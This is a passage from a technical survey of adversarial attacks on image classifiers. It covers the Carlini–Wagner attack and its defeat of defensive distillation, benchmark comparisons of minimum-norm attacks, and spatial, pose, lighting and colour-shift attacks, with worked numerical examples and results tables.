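*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews recent work on testing defences. It describes FGSM as the field's starting point, PGD training at a budget of 8/255 as the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, and AutoAttack as the yardstick for quicker tests. FGSM still has one practical use in such work, because an evaluator can compare it with PGD to look for masked gradients.

The review is a preprint by one independent researcher and is sometimes inexact. For example, it says Croce and Hein found overestimates of more than 10 points "in most cases", when they found them in 13 of 49. But it cites two peer-reviewed papers from 2025 in which masked gradients were still the central problem. Li and colleagues showed that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain settings, such as particular batch sizes and learning rates. Kassis and colleagues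 examined diffusion purification, a defence that runs each picture through a diffusion model to remove adversarial noise before classification. Earlier tests had computed the gradient through the diffusion model incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outcomes. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both errors, the apparent robustness collapsed.

Talluri also reports that an attack called Margin Decomposition did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It addresses a problem that can leave PGD with an image the classifier still labels correctly, even when PGD has a usable gradient at every step. A loss such as the difference between two logits has two terms, and if one term's gradient is much larger than the other's, the larger gradient can dominate the search and lead it away from the best direction.

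## The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change

PGD and AutoAttack search within a fixed perturbation budget, while a smallest-change attack returns the distance to the closest misclassified image it could find. An evaluator can use one set of these distances to calculate robust accuracy at every budget. Each distance is an upper bound on the true smallest distance, because the attack may have missed a closer image.

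Szegedy and colleagues had already framed the problem as finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept this general approach but compared several options for each part of it.

### The smallest change to a linear score

The three-pixel classifier from the discussion of FGSM gives a picture of a cat the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.8 = 0.25, and its answer changes to "dog" once the score falls below 0. The distance to the nearest misclassified picture depends on the norm used to measure it.

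| Smallest change in | Change d | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | −0.095, 0.048, −0.024 | 3 | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| L-infinity | −0.071, 0.071, −0.071 | 3 | 0.124 | 0.071 |
| L0 | −0.125, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

All three changes bring the score to exactly 0, so anything slightly larger flips the label. In L2, the shortest route to the border is at right angles to it, so each pixel changes in proportion to its weight. The distance is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights, or 0.25/√5.25. The L-infinity change is the smallest FGSM step that reaches the border. If only one pixel may change, the first requires the smallest change, 0.25/2, because it has the largest weight.

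DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2015, applies the L2 calculation to deep networks. It treats the network as linear around the current picture, moves to the nearest point that this approximation would misclassify, and repeats until the label changes, which takes only one move if the score is linear.

When the score is curved, DeepFool can stop farther from the original image than necessary. One example is the two-pixel score from the discussion of PGD, 0.10 − u − 0.5v + 10v². DeepFool's first move is to u = 0.080 and v = 0.040, where the score is 0.016 and the label is still correct. Further moves bring it practically to the border at (0.095, 0.036), which is 0.101 from the original. The nearest point on the border is about (0.094, 0.016), which is 0.096 away. DeepFool misses this point because it stops once it has crossed the border and does not search along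 it for a closer one.

### The objective and its logit term

Carlini and Wagner's attack weighs distance against success throughout the search. For a chosen wrong label t, the L2 version solves

minimise ‖d‖₂² + c · g(x + d) over d, with every value of x + d between 0 and 1

where

g(x′) = max(largest logit other than z_t − z_t, −κ)

If the current label has a logit of 4.0 and the target label has 3.2, the term g is 0.8. If a change to the picture moves the logits to 3.7 and 3.5, g falls to 0.2, and it reaches 0 when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, g stays at 0 once the target's logit is higher, so the optimiser can then improve the result only by making d smaller. The number κ is a confidence margin. With κ = 5, g keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which gives a larger change but a more confident mistake.

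Carlini and Wagner chose this term after comparing seven on MNIST, with 1,000 attacks each. For randomly chosen target labels, the logit term and the usual cross-entropy loss both succeeded every time, but the logit term produced smaller changes, with an average L2 distance of 3.47 compared with 4.35. Three other terms, which used the softmax probabilities, failed in about half of the attacks.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a target's logit rises almost in a straight line between the original picture and the adversarial one, while its probability stays close to zero for much of the way and then rises steeply. For one of the losses based on probabilities, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original and one half at the closest adversarial picture. The constant c must therefore be enormous to change the picture at all. Near the decision boundary, that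 value is far too large, so the distance term has almost no influence on the search.

### Keeping pixels in range and choosing c

An optimiser may push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. Clipping the values after every step is the simple answer, but it can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead replace each pixel value with a function of a new variable w:

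pixel value = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 2 gives 0.98 and w = −2 gives 0.02. The optimiser, usually Adam, can therefore give w any value. This substitution contributes little to the quality of the result, although it is the best-known detail of the attack. With the logit term and random targets, clipping after each step gave an average distance of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 with tanh.

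The choice of c matters more. Suppose the three-pixel score is the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog", and the target is "dog". With c = 0.05, the objective is smallest at a change of (−0.050, 0.025, −0.0125), where the score is still 0.12, so the attack fails. Once c exceeds about 0.095, the minimum lies on the border, at the nearest misclassified point. A larger c does no harm in this linear case, but in a deep network it makes the first steps move quickly towards the border in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and the search often ends further from the original.

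The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger changes. The smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the smallest distance for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, so the attack rounds the final picture's values to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The changes are often so small that rounding can undo them. When that happens, a further search adjusts one pixel value at a time until the picture fools the classifier again. Carlini and Wagner report that this search never failed, and their success rates count only pictures that still fool the classifier after rounding.

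### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L0 norm has no useful gradient, because a pixel counts as one change whether it moves by 0.001 or by 1. The L0 version therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it estimates how much each pixel contributed by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of g. It then restores the least useful pixel to its original value, fixes it there, and runs the L2 attack on the rest.

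In the three-pixel example, the changes to the first, second and third pixels in the first run lower the score by 0.190, 0.048 and 0.012. The third pixel contributes least, so the attack holds it at its original value. The next run changes the first two pixels by −0.10 and 0.05. The second now contributes least, so the attack holds it too, and the first pixel must change by 0.125 on its own. Holding the first pixel as well would leave nothing to change, so the attack ends with one changed pixel. In real networks, eliminating pixels one by one may not find the smallest possible set.

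The gradient of the L-infinity norm depends only on the pixel with the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, minimizing the norm reduces only the first change. The second can grow past it in the next step, and the search goes back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each time the attack succeeds with all changes below it. The search ends when the attack can no longer do that.

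### How much closer the attack came

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 labelled correctly, the untargeted L2 attack needed an average distance of 0.32, with pixel values from 0 to 1. DeepFool needed 0.91, and both attacks succeeded on every photograph. JSMA was the earlier standard for L0. It starts with no changed pixels and adds them in pairs. For random targets on MNIST, the better of two JSMA variants changed 45 pixels on average, while the new attack changed 16. JSMA's search over pairs took too much computation for ImageNet, where the new attack reached a random target by changing 410 of 89,401 pixels.

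The L-infinity version brought much smaller gains. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, its average distance was 0.013, against 0.014 for iterative FGSM. With the easiest target for each attack, iterative FGSM had the smaller average distance, 0.0078 against 0.0092. This is an exception to Carlini and Wagner's claim that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones.

### Defensive distillation

The attack became known for breaking a defence that had seemed very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. They adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to copy a large one, and used two networks of the same size. Their method divides all logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

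1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives to every label for each training picture, also at temperature T.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues reported that the defence cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence at T = 100, the setting that had worked best, and their attacks produced the target label every time in all three norms. The average distances for random targets were as follows.

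| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That conclusion fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 results, where the L2 distance nearly doubled. Still, a distance of 0.60 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture is a root-mean-square change of less than 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. In a separate MNIST test, they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and L2 distance.

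The defence failed because it hid the gradient without moving the border very far. If the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 3, 1 and 0, the probability of "cat" is 0.84 at T = 1 but 0.34 at T = 100, hardly more than for the other two. A network trained at T = 100 must therefore produce logits about a hundred times larger to be equally confident. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in the undefended network and 482 in the distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, as in the earlier example of logits multiplied by 100. The logit term does not use the softmax, so it still has a gradient.

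Carlini and Wagner did not need their full attack to break the distillation defence. The old L-BFGS search worked again once they gave it their logit term, and they note that dividing the logits by T would also have fixed it. Distillation still stopped FGSM after the division, and they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, a 2019 paper, later reported that much simpler attacks, including a targeted gradient sign method, could also bypass the defence. Distillation's strong results thus reflected weaknesses in the attacks its designers had tried.

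Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the defended network's gradient. They built pictures on an undefended MNIST network, with the margin κ set high so that the network was confidently wrong, and gave those pictures to a distilled network. At κ = 40, nearly all of them fooled the distilled network too. For pictures to transfer between two undefended networks, κ = 20 was enough. They recommended this as a standard test of defences, because it can expose a weak defence even when gradients are completely blocked.

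### The cost in steps and tuning

Finding these smaller distances takes more computing time. To compare the seven terms, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps for each, for a total of 200,000 steps, or 400,000 passes through the network, for one picture and one target. The strongest PGD attack in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST test, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, needs about 4,000 passes. The L2 and L-infinity versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack were generally 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, though none of the attacks took longer than a few minutes per picture.

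Much of this effort is unnecessary for most pictures. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) used 10 values of c with 500 steps each, after checking that more steps did not reduce the distance. But such a check applies only to the network and data set tested. The user must also choose a step size and a starting value for c, and poor choices lead to distances that are too large.

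### Faster attacks after Carlini–Wagner

Later smallest-change attacks avoid the search for c. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) takes gradient steps inside a limit, as PGD does, but adjusts the limit during the run. If the current picture fools the classifier, FMN shrinks the limit towards the smallest successful change so far, and otherwise it expands the limit. On the three-pixel score, the attack would succeed with an L2 limit of 0.2 and fail with 0.1, so FMN would shrink the first limit and expand the second, settling near 0.109 within a single run. Like FMN, an earlier L2 attack called decoupled direction and norm (DDN) separates the length of its steps from the size of the gradient. AutoAttack's smallest-change attack, FAB, dates from 2020.

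Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but their comparisons differ in networks, settings and computing time. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) therefore tested 102 implementations of published attacks in *AttackBench*, all with the same limit of 2,000 passes through the network per picture. They recorded the smallest distance any attack found for each picture, then scored each attack by how close it came to these distances across all perturbation budgets.

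For example, suppose the smallest known distances for two correctly labelled pictures are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. An attack that finds distances of 0.15 and 0.3 averages 0.225. One that finds nothing is given 0.3 for both pictures, so it averages 0.3. The first attack therefore scores (0.3 − 0.225)/(0.3 − 0.2), or 75%.

The following percentage scores are for L2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks. One network is undefended, and the others use a certified defence by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training by Stutz and colleagues, a gradient-masking defence by Xiao and colleagues, and adversarial training with extra data by Wang and colleagues.

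| Attack | Undefended | Zhang | Stutz | Xiao | Wang | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

FAB does well on four networks but fails on Xiao and colleagues' network. It also had no effect on that network in Croce and Hein's evaluation. DeepFool comes last but needs by far the least computation. On Wang and colleagues' network, it used 113 passes per picture, while DDN used almost 2,000.

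The Carlini–Wagner attack did not make the top five in L2 or L-infinity, and its L-infinity version was among the five worst on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues had to cut its default number of steps to fit the limit on passes, which put it at a disadvantage. Its low rank therefore shows that it is inefficient, but leaves open how close it would come with the time its designers gave it. Scores also depend on the software. On Stutz and colleagues' network, the L2 attack scored 44.8% in one library's version and 95.2% in another's. The scores also need some caution, because one faulty version of Auto-PGD is listed at 66% when the definition implies a score near zero. It made a single pass and fooled the undefended network only on the 5% of pictures the network already got wrong.

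Attacks designed for a fixed budget did surprisingly well at finding small changes, so an evaluator who wants to measure distances does not necessarily need an attack built for that purpose. Cinà and colleagues ran these attacks at several budgets, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success, then narrowed the range by binary search. Used this way, Auto-PGD tied with DDN in L2 on CIFAR-10, and its targeted version came first in L-infinity on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

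*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the Carlini–Wagner attack as a stronger benchmark than FGSM that needs more computation. Specialists in smallest-change attacks now largely use other methods. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled groups of attacks from a pool that includes DDN, FMN and a smallest-change version of Auto-PGD, but leaves out Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and FAB. With up to 12,000 passes per picture, their groups matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended networks in L2 and on 10 of 13 in L-infinity, measured by the same kind of score as in *AttackBench*. The margins in L-infinity were mostly less than one percentage point, and Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's full curve from its results at ten budgets.

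They also found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking when the L2 budget was varied. The full curve is useful because a defence that leads at the standard budget may fall behind at a larger one, which a test at a single budget cannot reveal.

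## Rotating, shifting and warping the image

Even a small movement can be large in every pixel norm, so a noise budget that allows it also allows changes that ruin the picture. For example, if a row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 shifts one place to the right and the last value re-enters on the left, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0 and still has its stripes. Painting all four pixels grey (0.5) would erase the stripes, but that change is half as large in both L2 and L-infinity. Attackers who move pixels therefore limit how far the pixels move instead of how much their values change.

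### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, first circulated under the title *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, studied the simplest movements. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with finding in 2015 that small rotations and shifts can fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their own question was how an attacker can best find the harmful ones. The attack has three settings, an angle θ and two distances δu and δv. It moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, to

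u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The rotation could be up to 30 degrees in either direction. Each shift could be up to roughly 10% of the picture's width, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. These changes are visible. A 30-degree rotation moves a pixel that is 100 pixels from the centre by about 52 pixels. Black fills the corners that the picture no longer covers.

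Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching for the worst settings:

- **Gradient:** start from random settings and take 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss.
- **Worst of k:** draw k random settings, usually ten, and keep the one on which the classifier does worst.
- **Grid:** try every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 in all.

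The gradient search needs the classifier's weights, while the other two need only its outputs. The table below gives the percentage of all test images that networks with standard training still classified correctly, with a single random setting included for comparison.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
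| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Full grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Rotation did more damage than shifting. On CIFAR-10, a grid of shifts alone left 66.2% accuracy and a grid of rotations alone left 24.7%.

The networks failed even when no part of the picture left the frame. Engstrom and colleagues placed the pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on these padded pictures. The grid reduced their accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

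### Why the grid beat the gradient

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as much harm as one random guess, because the shape of the loss caused the search to get stuck. Athalye and colleagues list a white-box attack doing worse than a black-box one as one sign of a masked gradient, but these models had no defence that could mask it.

Suppose a classifier's score for the right label changes with the angle as follows, and a negative score means a wrong label.

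| Angle | 0° | 4° | 8° | 12° | 16° | 20° | 24° | 28° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

A gradient search that starts at 0 degrees stops near 4 degrees, because the score rises on both sides. A grid search still tries 24 degrees, regardless of the scores at smaller angles. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for real pictures, they found many low peaks of this kind, and on MNIST they also found wide flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled a network often lay in separate intervals, with angles that didn't fool it in between.

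Noise attacks also search an uneven loss, but Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs reached nearly the same loss from every starting point. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of settings explains the difference. When a search over 150,528 pixel values gets stuck, it can usually make progress by changing other pixels, whereas a search over three settings has few alternatives. The small number of settings also makes a grid search practical, since trying just two options for each of 150,528 pixel values would take 2 to the power of 150,528 attempts.

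Random guessing works well because a significant fraction of pictures had harmful settings at 20% or more of the grid points, though most had only a few. For a picture with exactly 20%, ten random guesses have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one harmful setting.

An evaluator who relied on the gradient attack could therefore badly overestimate a network's robustness. On an ImageNet network trained on rotated and shifted pictures, the gradient attack left accuracy at 66.1%, almost the same as without an attack, while the grid search reduced it to 32.9%. Even the grid search gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because it tests ImageNet shifts 12 pixels apart and misses everything between them.

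### What training and voting recovered

Training against L-infinity noise gave little or no protection. On MNIST, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 1.2% under the grid of rotations and shifts, compared with 26.0% for the network with standard training. Under shifts alone, the noise-trained network scored 34.1% and the standard network 89.8%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the grid was 6.0% with noise training and 2.8% with standard training. Engstrom and colleagues did not report results for an ImageNet network trained against noise. When they combined noise with rotations and shifts, the accuracy losses roughly added up, which suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit largely separate weaknesses.

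The obvious defence is augmentation, which means rotating and shifting each training picture at random. A stricter version, worst-of-10 training, tries ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. It takes about six times as long as standard training. Another defence is voting, in which the network classifies several copies of the picture, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and the defender returns the most common label. Defenders can add voting to any network without retraining it.

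The following table gives percentage accuracy under the grid for networks trained on the same range of movements that the attacker may use.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Standard, with voting | 18.8 | 7.9 | 40.2 |
| Augmentation | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Augmentation, with voting | 95.3 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
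| Worst-of-10, with voting | 97.0 | 77.3 | 56.5 |

Widening the training range to 40 degrees and 4 pixels raised the last row to 98.5% on MNIST and 81.5% on CIFAR-10, but did not help on ImageNet. So augmentation nearly solved the problem for digits but hardly helped on ImageNet, where it also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.0% to 66.0%. Worst-of-10 training avoided that loss.

Voting helps if the attacker has found an isolated setting that fools the network, because the network then classifies most of the copies correctly, but it hurts if the network is also wrong about most of the nearby settings. With standard training on CIFAR-10, voting also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%.

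Some of the recovered accuracy depended on the black corners. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black filling kept 59.9% accuracy under a grid attack that also used black, but only 40.6% when a mirror image of the picture filled the corners. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 57.0% with black and 52.6% with the mirror image.

### stAdv: a displacement for every pixel

A rotation moves the whole picture rigidly. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, instead let every pixel move on its own, in an attack they called stAdv. Each pixel i of the new picture has a flow vector (Δu, Δv), which points to the place (uᵢ, vᵢ) in the original from which the pixel takes its value. That place usually lies between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four pixels q around it:

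x′ᵢ = Σ x_q (1 − |uᵢ − u_q|)(1 − |vᵢ − v_q|)

This is called bilinear resampling. Suppose the place lies a quarter of the way from the left pair of pixels to the right pair, and halfway between the upper and lower ones. Each left pixel then gets a weight of 0.375 and each right pixel a weight of 0.125, so if the left pair is black (0) and the right pair is white (1), the new value is 0.25. If all four pixels have the same value, the displacement changes nothing, so the attack can only work where the picture has edges or texture. A weighted average stays between the values it combines, so the pixels never leave the valid range.

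The attack then minimises

g(x′) + τ · Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

where g is Carlini and Wagner's logit term, the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q, and τ sets the weight of the smoothness penalty. If two neighbours both move half a pixel to the right, they add nothing to the penalty. If one moves half a pixel right and the other half a pixel left, they add 1. The penalty therefore limits distortion but not movement as such, and shifting the whole picture costs nothing.

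Gradient search worked well again when the attack had two variables per pixel. Xiao and colleagues used L-BFGS, the optimiser from the first attack on deep networks, and made each of three MNIST networks give the chosen wrong label for at least 99.95% of attacked pictures. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the rates were 99.6% and 98.8%. These results are consistent with the idea that gradient search failed for rotations because they have so few settings.

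The displacements were largest near edges. When the attack made a classifier label a photograph of a mountain bike as a "goldfish", a "Maltese dog" and a "tabby cat", nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike. Xiao and colleagues also showed people an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Over 2,740 trials, people chose the warped picture 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

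Against networks adversarially trained on noise, stAdv succeeded on 28% to 50% of pictures. The same networks held two noise attacks, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, below 10% on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 both attacks exceeded 20% against one network. Xiao and colleagues' statement that the networks held both attacks below 10% is therefore true only of their MNIST results. They do not make clear whether they built new pictures for each defended network. If they reused pictures built on undefended networks, attacking the defended networks directly would probably succeed more often.

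Blurring the warped CIFAR-10 pictures before classification, by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 square, restored the right label for 45% to 50% of them. But stAdv succeeded nearly every time when it attacked a network that included the blur. Unlike stAdv, *STBA* (2024) doesn't need the network's weights, because it estimates the gradient from queries. It warps only the fine detail of a picture.

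### ADef: the smallest warp

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) adapts DeepFool to the same kind of warp. The effect of moving a pixel on the classifier's score is roughly the score's gradient at that pixel multiplied by how steeply the image's brightness or colour changes there. ADef uses this estimate to find the smallest set of displacements that should bring the score to the border between two labels. It smooths the displacements, applies them, and repeats until the label changes. The attack counts as a success only if no pixel has moved by more than 3 pixels.

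On ImageNet, ADef fooled Inception-v3 on 98.9% of the photographs it had classified correctly, usually after about four rounds. The largest displacement in each picture averaged 0.6 pixels, and the largest change in a pixel value averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 26 times a common noise budget of 2/255. Alaifari and colleagues still describe the results as almost imperceptible. Stronger smoothing made the attack harder, and the widest filter they tried reduced its success rate to 67.5%.

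A warp can also change what a picture shows. In one MNIST example, ADef bent the top of a 4 until it looked a little like a 9. If people begin to read the digit differently, the network's answer is no longer clearly a mistake.

Alaifari and colleagues found that noise training did help against their attack. ADef succeeded on 6.7% and 20.4% of correctly classified digits for two PGD-trained MNIST networks, but on 54.2% and 45.1% for networks trained on ADef's own warps. This seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues, whose grid left a noise-trained MNIST network with 1.2% accuracy. The results probably differ partly because the grid allows larger movements and does not depend on the gradient, while ADef, like DeepFool, stops at the first border it crosses. On the one network design that both warping papers used, stAdv succeeded on 28.1% after PGD training, against ADef's 20.4%. ADef's low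 rates may therefore overstate how robust the networks were, and Alaifari and colleagues wanted ImageNet tests before drawing a firm conclusion.

### Changing the pose and the light

An attacker can't directly turn an object in depth or move a lamp in a flat photograph. With a differentiable renderer, the attacker can adjust the light or the shape of a surface as if it were a pixel value, then compute a new picture. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) introduced a renderer of this kind. In its example pictures, noise with an L-infinity norm of about 0.82 looks unrealistic, while rendered changes in light and shape with the same norm look much more natural.

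*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) searched over the poses of 3D models of familiar objects. For objects that networks easily recognised in their usual pose, 97% of the pose space led to a wrong label. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50. These transfer rates are less remarkable if all three networks get nearly every unusual pose wrong, because their mistakes must then overlap almost completely.

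Some views hide an object from people too, so a model's mistake about an unusual pose doesn't always make the image adversarial. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) gives the example of a painting seen from an angle that conceals its structure. But people are generally good at recognising objects in unusual poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka and Abbas (2024) found that people did better than leading image classifiers of the time and most of the vision-language models tested, which answer questions about pictures in words. The exception was Gemini 1.5, which performed very well. When people saw each picture only briefly, their performance dropped to the level of the networks, so recognising an object in an unusual pose seems to take extra time.

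Training on more data reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks on rendered objects and found that accuracy fell by an average of 29.5% from upright to unusual poses. The best network, trained on about 300 million pictures, lost 14.5%.

The pattern is similar for lighting in real photographs. *SNAP* (2025) tested how camera settings and lighting affect vision models, and found that all classifiers did worse on photographs that were too dark or too bright, especially the dark ones. The only models above 80% accuracy had at least 200 million weights and were trained on at least 400 million pictures.

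### Rotations and shifts in newer networks

The effects found in early work still occur, but their size today is uncertain because newer tests use different movements from those in Engstrom and colleagues' grid. The clearest evidence is for shifts. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT, a transformer-based image classifier, against an attacker who could choose the worst shift from a grid. ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for one version and from 70.4% to 50.9% for a smaller one.

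Part of the cause is aliasing. For example, a layer that shrinks the row 0, 1, 0, 1 by keeping every second value keeps 0, 0. If the row shifts by one pixel to 1, 0, 1, 0, the same layer keeps 1, 1. Averaging neighbouring values before shrinking gives 0.5, 0.5 in both cases. Michaeli and Soudry added filters that do this more precisely and replaced other parts of the network that depend on absolute position. The worst shift then lowered the larger version's accuracy only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but the changes required more computation.

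These shifts were cyclic, so the pixels that left on one side came back on the other, whereas a moving camera brings new content into the frame. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated such movements and found that a one-pixel shift could still fool networks designed to handle cyclic shifts 11% of the time. In leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, whose internal features other programs reuse, a one-pixel shift significantly changed the features of about 40% of test pictures. Their method reduced the rate at which one-pixel shifts fooled such models to below 5%, but lowered accuracy by 1%.

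Recent results on rotation measure average harm rather than the worst case. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained with rotated pictures scored 94.9% on upright CIFAR-10 pictures and 90.1% on pictures turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees. A transformer's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.7%. Turning each picture upright before classifying it raised the ResNet-50's scores to 96.5% on upright pictures and 95.6% on rotated ones. These losses are small, but good average results are a poor guide to what an attacker who can choose the angle would achieve. Engstrom and colleagues' augmented CIFAR-10 network scored 90.9% under random movements but 58.9% under the grid.

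Networks without such training can still perform much worse after a single rotation. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2's features on segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object. The overlap with the correct regions stayed at 0.76 after a cyclic shift but fell to 0.46 after a 90-degree rotation.

A network's features may also contain information about a rotation that the network doesn't use well. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), a simple linear classifier identified the angle of a rotated handwritten character from the image features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, choosing correctly among nine angles 83.3% of the time. The full model scored only 50.7% on a rotation task with the same kind of characters.

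## Changing the colours of the image

People name objects mainly by their shape, which psychologists call the shape bias. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that an attacker could therefore recolour a whole picture as long as the shapes in it stayed the same. They converted each pixel's red, green and blue levels to hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on a colour wheel that runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Saturation is the strength of the colour, with 0 meaning grey. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue levels. Their attack adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and leaves value unchanged.

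### One shift for every pixel

A red pixel with RGB levels (200, 60, 60) has a hue of 0 degrees, a value of 200 and a saturation of (200 − 60)/200 = 0.7. Rotating its hue by 120 degrees turns it green, (60, 200, 60). Two channels change by 140 levels each, so the L-infinity norm of the change is 140, more than 17 times the common noise budget of 8. The same rotation leaves a grey pixel unchanged because grey has no hue.

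The search uses only the classifier's answers, with no gradient:

1. Draw a hue shift at random from the whole wheel.
2. Draw a saturation shift at random between −i/1000 and i/1000, where i is the number of trials so far.
3. Apply both shifts to every pixel, and clip the saturations to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise try again, up to 1,000 times.

Large saturation shifts make a picture look either grey or garish, so Hosseini and Poovendran changed only the hue in the first trial and then widened the saturation range slowly. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that three networks classified correctly.

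| Network | No attack | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standard training | 93.6 | 5.7 |
| Mądry and colleagues' noise-trained network | 87.3 | 8.4 |
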